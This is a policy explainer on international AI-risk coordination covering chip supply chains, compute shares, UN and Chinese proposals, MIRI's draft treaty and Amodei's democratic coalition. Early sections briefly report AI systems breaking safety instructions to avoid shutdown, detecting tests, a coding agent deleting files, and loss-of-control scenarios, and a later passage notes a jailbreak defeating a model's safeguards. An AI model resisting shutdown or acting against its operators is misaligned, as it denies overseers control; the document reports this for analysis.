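# International Coordination on AI Risk Without All the Major Powers

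## The risks, the technology and the countries that matter

International coordination on AI risk is governments' effort to agree on common rules for the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The debate is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Companies in the United States and China develop nearly all of these systems, and the two governments distrust each other and lead rival diplomatic groupings. Other governments can either wait until both superpowers accept the same rules or begin without one or both of them. How sensible it is to begin early depends a good deal on which danger the rules are meant to prevent.

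### Four dangers and how far they travel

People most often cite the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as reasons for international rules. These dangers don't all cross borders in the same way, and automated research arguably harms nobody abroad until something else goes wrong.

Criminals are already using AI to help with cyberattacks. The UN General Assembly created a panel of forty experts in 2025 to assess AI, and the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes documented cases and warns that more advanced systems may let novices do the same. The harm crosses borders easily. An attacker in one country can use a model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third, and the third country may have had no influence over the attacker or the model.

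A country can reduce this risk alone by patching its own networks, but it can't cut off the supply of capable models. The supply is hardest to restrict for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse of such models as "almost none", because users can retrain them for malicious purposes.

AI could give people without biological weapons expertise the knowledge to cause harm, or help experts design new weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite analysts who think this could shift the balance towards attackers, including non-state ones. Whether the harm crosses borders depends on the agent. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so it mostly hurts those near the release. A contagious agent can spread from one country to another, so even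 a careful country can be harmed by another's mistake. This makes it important how many countries must cooperate before the danger falls.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators didn't intend and they can't correct or stop it. The United Nations panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Much of the resulting harm could be quite local, such as a coding agent ignoring its instructions and deleting one company's files.

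Most calls for a treaty are motivated by a larger risk, that of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion on this into three camps. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of such a system, with human extinction or permanent subjugation as the likely result. That harm would reach everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first country or company to build superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over the rest. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military or economic order. Many experts hedge between the camps. A government that leans towards the replacement doctrine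 has much less reason to want worldwide limits, so some disagreements about treaties are really disagreements about which doctrine is right.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of building their successors. Amadori and colleagues argue that it would make even a small lead keep growing. Today the number and ability of human researchers limit how fast AI improves. Once AI does the research, that limit disappears, and AI may also ease the next one, computing power, by helping to design better chips and produce them faster. Whoever automates research first then improves faster than everyone behind them.

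All of this could take place inside one company's data centres, and the risks to other countries would be indirect. Developers in a hurry have less time to check what they have built, which makes loss of control more likely. Rivals may also fear that they will soon be unable to defend themselves, and Rendall and colleagues argue that even unfounded fears of this kind could make states quick to act in a crisis. There are serious doubts about this whole picture. Their paper also cites sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production, and others who expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

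The number of actors who could cause the harm also differs from risk to risk. Thousands of people anywhere in the world could misuse a capable model for a cyberattack. At least for now, only a handful of developers could automate frontier research or be the first to build a superintelligence. A rule against either would have to bind the few countries that host them.

### How a frontier model is made, and where

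Frontier models need enormous quantities of compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing power they provide. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the research institute IAPS, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers, which go into racks in a data centre.

American companies design most AI chips. The United Nations panel lists Nvidia among the companies that hold 80% or more of their market. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from the Stanford University institute HAI, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute, a different measure, at over 60%. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves. Google has kept most of its chips for its own data centres, so a count of chip sales would largely miss them. Huawei is China's main chip designer. The research group Epoch AI estimates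 in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories print the circuits onto discs of silicon. TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but the world still depends on one company in Taiwan for this step.

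TSMC in turn depends on the Netherlands. To print the finest circuit patterns, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength. The dominant supplier of these machines is the Dutch company ASML. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's inability to make or import advanced lithography equipment has severely hampered its efforts to produce AI chips at home.

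The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory, and TSMC joins it to the processor in a single package. Memory has become the chain's main bottleneck. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI describes all three makers as effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Chinese customers bought large amounts of this memory until US export controls cut off sales after December 2024. Four American chip designers took nearly all of the supply in the second half of 2025.

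Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. These totals are a poor guide to AI strength because a small server hall counts the same as a giant campus. Germany has more data centres than China, for example, but is not generally considered ahead of it in AI.

Finally, a developer trains the model by running huge amounts of text and other data through the chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's parameters. Further training then shapes how the model behaves. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The United Nations panel cites the same index but gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, possibly because the database behind the index keeps growing. Companies produced more than 90% of these models, so a government that signs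 an agreement on frontier AI is mostly making promises about what private firms will do.

The United States has a strong position at nearly every step of the chain except fabrication and lithography. China has capable developers and is building substitutes for the hardware it can't buy. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea build few frontier models, but each supplies something that neither superpower can quickly replace. Some middle powers (states with substantial economic or technological strength that can't match the superpowers in frontier AI) therefore have more influence over the hardware than their own AI industries would suggest. That doesn't necessarily mean a coalition could deny chips to outsiders.

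### Who has the computing power

The most quoted figures on computing power come from the United Nations panel, which reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. UN News (2026) repeated the US and Chinese figures, which have since appeared in much policy writing.

The panel took these shares from Pilz and colleagues, who used company announcements, existing rankings and web searches to find about 500 machines with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The list includes only machines the researchers could find, so they may not be the 500 largest in existence. The panel writes "largest-known" in the body of its report but leaves out "known" in the summary.

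Other qualifications were also dropped. The data stop in March 2025, sixteen months before the panel published, and the leading machines had been doubling in performance every nine months. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and they warn that adding a single system could noticeably shift the distribution. They recorded each machine's location, which doesn't establish who owns or uses it, since a company can rent computing power in another country over the internet. They still think the country shares are about right, because they checked them against other data. However, staff at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds, because so much of China's infrastructure is hidden.

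Using customs records, Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Ownership looks more uneven, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

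That 5% excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and chips that smugglers brought in. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total is roughly 20 million, so the middle estimate would add about three percentage points to China's share, and the top of the range would more than double that share.

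The United States has 70 to 75% of the world's AI compute however it is counted, while estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15%. Rules without the United States would therefore miss most of the world's AI compute, and rules without China would miss much less. China's share could still matter. Users other than the top developers have much of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI notes, so even a tenth of the total might be enough to train a frontier model if a government gathered it in one place. As far as outsiders can tell, China hasn't done that yet. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

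### What an agreement can be

People who argue about an international agreement on AI often have quite different things in mind.

The lightest form of coordination is a declaration, in which governments state shared aims and face no legal consequence if they ignore them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted nine declarations at their June 2026 summit in France. Declarations are quick, and reluctant states give up little by signing them. In July all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which requires even less of them because it is a forum for discussion. Its current mandate covers only one more session.

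A binding treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. A state that stays out is a non-party and has no obligations under it. Negotiators usually set a participation threshold, the number or weight of states that must join before the treaty takes effect. If the obligations are serious, members will also want verification, a way to check that the others comply. A treaty can also set up an organisation without limiting anyone's AI. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials present it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation.

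Supply-chain pacts deal with who makes and sells the hardware. The main example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, and Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The text isn't binding. It covers secure supply, so a country could follow it and still build dangerous AI.

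In a two-state dialogue, officials from two governments, here the United States and China, deal with each other directly. Only two parties have to agree, and the result can be as modest as an emergency phone line. Other countries have no say in what the two decide, but are affected by it, or by their failure to decide.

A club gives its members benefits that outsiders don't get, or penalises outsiders, so that countries have a reason to join. These forms overlap. Pax Silica is legally a declaration but in substance a supply-chain pact, and it could acquire some features of a club. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, which would start with a trial at Panama's ports and, if that works, extend to other members.

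People working from much the same facts disagree about which countries have to take part. Some think rules achieve little unless both the United States and China accept them, because either could build the dangerous systems alone. Others would start with a coalition of democracies, which control most of the chip supply chain, and bring in other countries later. A third group wants the middle powers to act together without waiting for either superpower. A fourth opposes binding international rules altogether and thinks a country protects itself best by leading in AI and setting its own rules at home.

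## The case that nothing works without both the United States and China

People who think AI safety needs a global effort usually start from the fact that dangerous AI can harm countries that had no part in building it. They disagree about how to organise it. Some want universal institutions, mostly under the United Nations, in which every country helps to write the rules. Others think the United States and China have to agree first, and could then bring in most other countries and hold back the rest. On either view, an agreement that left out either superpower would leave much of the danger in place.

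### Rules that every country helps to write

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for governments to have the power to block frontier models that fail independent tests. He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and restrict adversaries' access to them. In a reply for the Toda Peace Institute, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) agrees that governments need binding powers at home but objects to the coalition.

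Ryan argues that the risks Amodei describes, such as biological weapons and loss of control, would threaten both members and non-members of a coalition. This does not show that every country at risk has to take part. Barbados, for example, could suffer badly from an engineered pandemic, but nobody there is training frontier models. A rule that stopped developers elsewhere from releasing dangerous models would protect Barbados even if it had not signed the agreement.

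His argument about verification comes closer to showing that both superpowers must take part. To check compliance, inspectors need to see the places where the risk lies, which may include places the coalition doesn't trust. If the United States or China stayed out, inspectors would see only part of the frontier development that worries them most.

Ryan also argues that those who must obey the rules should have some part in writing them. This matters most for developing countries, which appear in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits a coalition might hand out. Many are badly exposed to biological and cyber risks because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak cyber defences and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan doubts they would cooperate with a system rich countries designed without them. He thinks excluding them is especially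 awkward for democracies, whose standing as rule-makers depends on letting others take part.

He would start with a UN General Assembly process on how to verify rules for frontier AI, beginning before the next major leap in capability. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Arms-control specialists would help design checks that work even between rivals. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This step would probably be the hardest, because it would give outsiders authority over American and Chinese companies' most valuable products.

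UN Secretary-General António Guterres makes a similar case. In a July 2026 speech in Geneva (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), he argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect no one. He wants countries to agree on minimum standards for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. Eleven days later in Shanghai, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (*Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026).

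In November, Guterres told the UN Security Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that voluntary pauses by developers or countries won't solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied.

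At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that they can learn from one another.

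### What China means by inclusive rules

Chinese officials also call for global rules, but they talk about development at least as much as about danger. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, contrasted a solo performance by one country with a symphony of international cooperation, according to China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). He presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization as an answer to the call of the Global South, or developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Under its founding agreement, the organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

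The organisation had 38 founding members by November, up from 29 in July. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning commission, gave the new figure and said China wants all countries to develop AI that suits their own cultures and needs. The state broadcaster CRI reported the remarks in *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026).

Inclusion here means access to the technology as well as a voice in the rules, and it has wide appeal. Participants at the Barbados summit urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed shared regional pools of chips so that every country would have some basic computing power. The two aims can conflict, because letting each country decide what kind of AI suits it leaves less room for limits that bind everyone.

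Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a large group of mostly Chinese experts who wrote *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. The paper argues that because data, algorithms and models move across borders, one country's regulations can do little to constrain the risks of AI, and no country can escape those risks. It concludes that the world needs a single system centred on the United Nations.

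They also criticize export controls, which they say haven't effectively restricted the spread of AI, may weaken the technological lead of the countries that impose them, and may make other countries less willing to cooperate on safety. This view suits China, the main target of American controls. The first claim is also debatable, since a lack of advanced lithography machines has badly hampered Chinese chip production. The claim about cooperation is harder to dismiss, because a government has less reason to accept a coalition's safety rules if that coalition is trying to keep it technologically behind.

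### A draft treaty with two governments in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, starts from the danger that people will lose control of a superintelligence and die as a result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards such a system, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

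Scher and colleagues think both superpowers are needed because other developers would catch up if either kept going. They roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in around six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The limits therefore have to reach every country, but Scher and colleagues think the two governments together have enough influence to get nearly all other states to join and to suppress dangerous projects in those that refuse.

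An executive council would sit at the top of the system. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree on every decision. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, set the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. Each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The two members could add others later, or invite countries to join a discussion without a vote.

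The central rule limits the scale of training, which Scher and colleagues measure in floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developer reports the run beforehand and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree |
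| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, when training an existing model further | Banned, with the same possible exemptions |

The draft's limit on training computation is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit computation instead because it is easier to measure and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

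A limit on training can't be enforced without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and place it in a facility open to monitoring. Sixteen of these processors cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models on them.

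The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At realistic speeds, a cluster of that size performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, where reporting begins, and about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Someone could therefore use a small unregistered cluster for modest training in secret, but a prohibited run would be very slow.

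Better algorithms would make this calculation out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 processors could produce in about nine days what had previously taken two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but think it is unavoidable here.

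A member leaving the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or move them out of the country. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes well beyond the withdrawal terms of past arms-control treaties, but they want to prevent a country from building up its hardware as a member and then leaving to race ahead. The United States and China seem unlikely to give up this equipment, however, so the clause would probably bind weaker members more tightly than the two most important ones.

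### Terms for countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to every country, while the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in a separate post that the treaty could work without worldwide adoption. These positions are compatible because the treaty can affect countries that don't sign it. The team considers the number of members less important than where the chips are. It is vital that countries with very large stocks of advanced chips join, but a country with few could stay out without creating the same danger.

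The team would first try to make joining worthwhile. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer members would give poorer ones technical support and help with costs. Members would also normally get approval to buy AI chips. Non-parties would normally be refused both chips and chip-making machines, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. They could still rent computing power in member countries over the internet, but members would monitor its use and could later end that access too.

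Coalition members might also ban imports of AI services from non-parties, partly to protect their own companies from competing with foreign firms that spend less on safety. They could add wider trade sanctions and visa bans if needed.

A country that still tried to build superintelligence could face what the draft calls protective actions. These include cyberattacks on its AI projects, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. Any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and end once the threat was gone. Members promise not to treat such an action as aggression, but a country that has not joined might well regard an attack on a data centre as an act of war.

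Even harmless outsiders would cause some trouble. Members would have to monitor them, and a dishonest member could move its research to one of their countries. A few skilled researchers who relocated could make a large difference, because few people can advance frontier AI. Outsiders could also keep improving algorithms until they needed far fewer chips, although the MIRI team thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.

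These terms help explain why China can't be one of the outsiders. The MIRI team says that if the United States, China and their close allies were all inside, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with capable developers and its own emerging chip industry. China also has nuclear weapons, so a threat to strike its data centres would be less believable and far more dangerous than the same threat against a small state. The coalition would face the same problems if the United States stayed out.

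### Would universal talks produce anything strong enough?

Critics of the universal route say that negotiations among nearly two hundred countries are slow and tend to end with whatever the most reluctant government will accept. A September 2026 Security Council meeting on AI somewhat supports this. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to make common rules under the United Nations and strengthen oversight. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. China's ambassador called for equal attention to development and security.

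A text that all four governments could accept would probably contain neither a limit on training nor international inspectors. Ryan discusses a similar difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention. Negotiators spent a decade on a system for checking compliance, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that countries should begin early because good checks take a long time to design. That is a sensible response to slow negotiations, but it does less to prevent weak texts. The 2001 case also suggests that one major power can wreck a universal process, so universal institutions would still depend on Washington and Beijing.

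Universal talks may be better suited to less ambitious tasks. Countries can share accident reports or use the same tests without agreeing on a halt, and both would be useful if a stricter agreement came later.

### Would two governments have the right to decide for everyone?

The MIRI draft avoids slow negotiations by giving the important decisions to two governments, but this creates a problem of consent. Other members could suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on it. A French company planning a medium-sized training run would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Guterres rejects a similar arrangement when he says that a handful of countries can't govern AI. The draft also fits poorly with Xi's symphony metaphor, since most members would have no say in the important decisions.

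Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects who already holds power over AI, and that fewer decision-makers can react faster when the technology changes. They expect that other countries with significant power or special influence over AI development may join. They also think governments will sign once they understand the danger, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten them all.

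This explains why two countries would dominate the treaty, but it doesn't give other countries a reason to trust them. That could become a practical problem as well as a moral one, because the export rules depend on Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. These suppliers could reasonably demand a say in decisions before they cooperate.

Taiwan would be particularly difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the rules without formally joining, as it already does with the main nuclear treaty. But the draft requires the council to approve transfers of chip-making equipment unanimously, even between members. If that rule applied to Taiwan, China could veto equipment purchases by Taiwan's most important industry.

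### Do Washington and Beijing fear the same thing?

A treaty led by two powers works only if both want it. Scher and colleagues admit that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the risk, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. But a leader could accept that figure and still decide to race, either because they fear the other side would cheat or because they hope to control the technology first.

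The two governments also seem to want different things from AI. Werbach's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025) describes an American administration that sees AI as a race it can and should win. China's leaders also want advantages in AI, but they treat it more as a means to economic growth and other ends, and human-level AI is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers. A freeze would also require unequal sacrifices from the two countries. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and an American president might find this a very large concession for a danger that advisers still dispute.

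Werbach nevertheless agrees that neither country can fully deal with the risks alone, and he thinks their positions may be closer than they appear. Both have an interest in preventing advanced systems from acting in ways their creators didn't intend. The United States and the Soviet Union found similar common ground during the Cold War, when neither wanted a misunderstanding to start a nuclear war. He is much less hopeful about agreement on uses of AI that also have military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack. Neither government is likely to give those up.

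Scher and colleagues describe one way the United States and China could start cooperating before they agree about superintelligence. The two governments would first issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. Next they would open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and give advance notice of very large training runs. Either government could accept most of these measures just to avoid being surprised by the other. Negotiations over the ban on large training runs would start only in the third stage, and by then both governments would have to believe that winning the race was more dangerous than stopping it.

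## The case for starting with a coalition of democracies

Supporters of a democratic coalition would start with countries that already trust each other, rather than wait until the United States and China both decide that the AI race is too dangerous. The members would agree on rules, share the technology, and make membership valuable enough that other countries ask to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for this since 2024, though he has added a good deal to the plan over time.

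### The entente strategy

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the American research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, building larger systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

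The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and would offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

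His reasons were about power and human rights. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, and he expected it to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. His outline of the strategy included no shared safety rules.

### The 2026 proposal

In June 2026 Amodei returned to the coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed a much larger role for it. His premise is that AI is likely to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, where a government could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to making drones and 10 million to weapons research. A country three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

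If this premise is right and a three-year lag would mean military helplessness, democracies have a strong reason to sacrifice almost anything else to stay ahead. If AI is more like earlier technologies, a lag would be damaging but survivable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would matter so little.

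Amodei gives the coalition six operating goals. The one with the most immediate effect on outsiders is for members to share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. He wants the United States to tighten its export controls on China, and US allies to adopt similar ones. Another goal is mutual defence, both using AI and against threats from AI. Members would share intelligence and make sure that together they had enough AI-run cyberdefences, drones, factories and classified computing power.

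Coordinating rules on AI's dangers would extend what Amodei wants at home. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a set amount of compute for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. If members used compatible standards, companies would have less paperwork and regulators could learn from each other how to measure the risks. Police and intelligence agencies would also work together against terrorists who try to build weapons with AI.

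These rules govern a model's release. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop large training runs before they began, whereas Amodei would let a company train a dangerous model and then block its release. Blocking release should work fairly well against criminals who need access to the model, but it would do less about a system that escapes its developer's control during training or internal use. Amodei accepts that governments may need harsher measures, perhaps relatively soon, but he doesn't want to write them before the danger is clearer.

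Two of the goals are economic. Members would spread AI's benefits faster, for example by approving new medicines through common procedures, and help bring those benefits to developing countries. They would also coordinate economic support if AI destroyed many jobs, because an unemployment crisis in one country can spread to its trading partners.

The remaining goal, rejecting AI-powered repression, works as a condition of membership. Members would need safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and subject their use abroad to oversight by courts and legislators. He would also stop government agencies from buying and analysing the bulk data that Americans hand to private companies. Current law allows this, so the United States, the coalition's most important member, would have to change its own laws to meet the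 standard.

Democracies with similar values would join the coalition first, followed by countries that are less naturally aligned but willing to meet the standards in exchange for the benefits. Amodei wants to make membership as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out clear, so the coalition would be a club in the usual sense. Ideally the whole world would join eventually, which would answer much of Ryan's objection that the dangers threaten outsiders too. If that proves impossible, Amodei thinks the coalition would still put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

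Amodei also promises that every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but it's hard to see how when the conditions cover surveillance, weapons and exports. He doesn't say who would decide whether a country qualifies or what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

### The appeal at Évian

A week after the essay appeared, Amodei took the case to G7 leaders at a working lunch on 17 June, during their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke at the lunch. All three urged Western powers to work together so that democracies continue to dominate AI, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

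They had somewhat different arrangements in mind. Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Altman wanted an international forum to set globally accepted standards for testing and give impartial analysis of the risks. He also said that everyone on Earth should benefit from the technology and work out for themselves how to use it, which doesn't fit easily with a plan to deny its main ingredient to adversaries.

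The Friday before the lunch, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took them offline to comply. This was awkward for anyone promising allies a share of American AI. Newsday (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction and pleaded with Donald Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States. Macron also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

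According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters after the lunch that the United States would lead the work on standards. He said standards could help ensure that other countries kept their access to frontier models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

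Access of this kind is probably the most valuable benefit the coalition could offer, but Washington controls it and can withdraw it within days. A government deciding whether to accept the coalition's conditions would want some assurance that it would keep its access in the next dispute. Macron's extra spending suggests that even a founding member might not rely on that access.

### Where the aims agree and where they conflict

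The proposal is meant to lower the risk of accidents (including loss of control), to keep autocracies from dominating the world, and to help the United States and its allies win a race against China. People often discuss these three aims as one, but preventing domination doesn't necessarily require winning. Bauschard, for instance, wants democracies to be strong enough to deter attacks and defend themselves, which they might manage while roughly level with China.

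Common rules would help prevent accidents whatever happens in China. Amodei explained in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that governments can bring all Western developers under the same law, so a careful company knows that its competitors have to be careful too, but that no authority can do this for the United States and China. Protecting models from theft keeps them away from criminals as well as foreign spies.

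A lead over China could also reduce accidents, because developers would be in less of a hurry. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that governments in a close race would also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It presents Chinese developers as less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are reasons to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they are much weaker evidence about which country's developers would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

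The aims conflict most obviously over speed. The 2024 strategy called for scaling quickly. According to Semafor's summary of his January 2026 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he was arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

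That combination drew criticism from both sides. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to the slowdown itself. Someone who mainly wants to win would see any time spent on caution as an advantage for the other side.

The chip embargo could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety, a danger that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group saw in export controls generally. Anthropic, by contrast, expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it leverage. This is plausible if China's leaders conclude they can't catch up and decide to bargain. But they might see an "eternal 1991" as permanent defeat, and respond by stealing more technology or taking more risks to close the gap.

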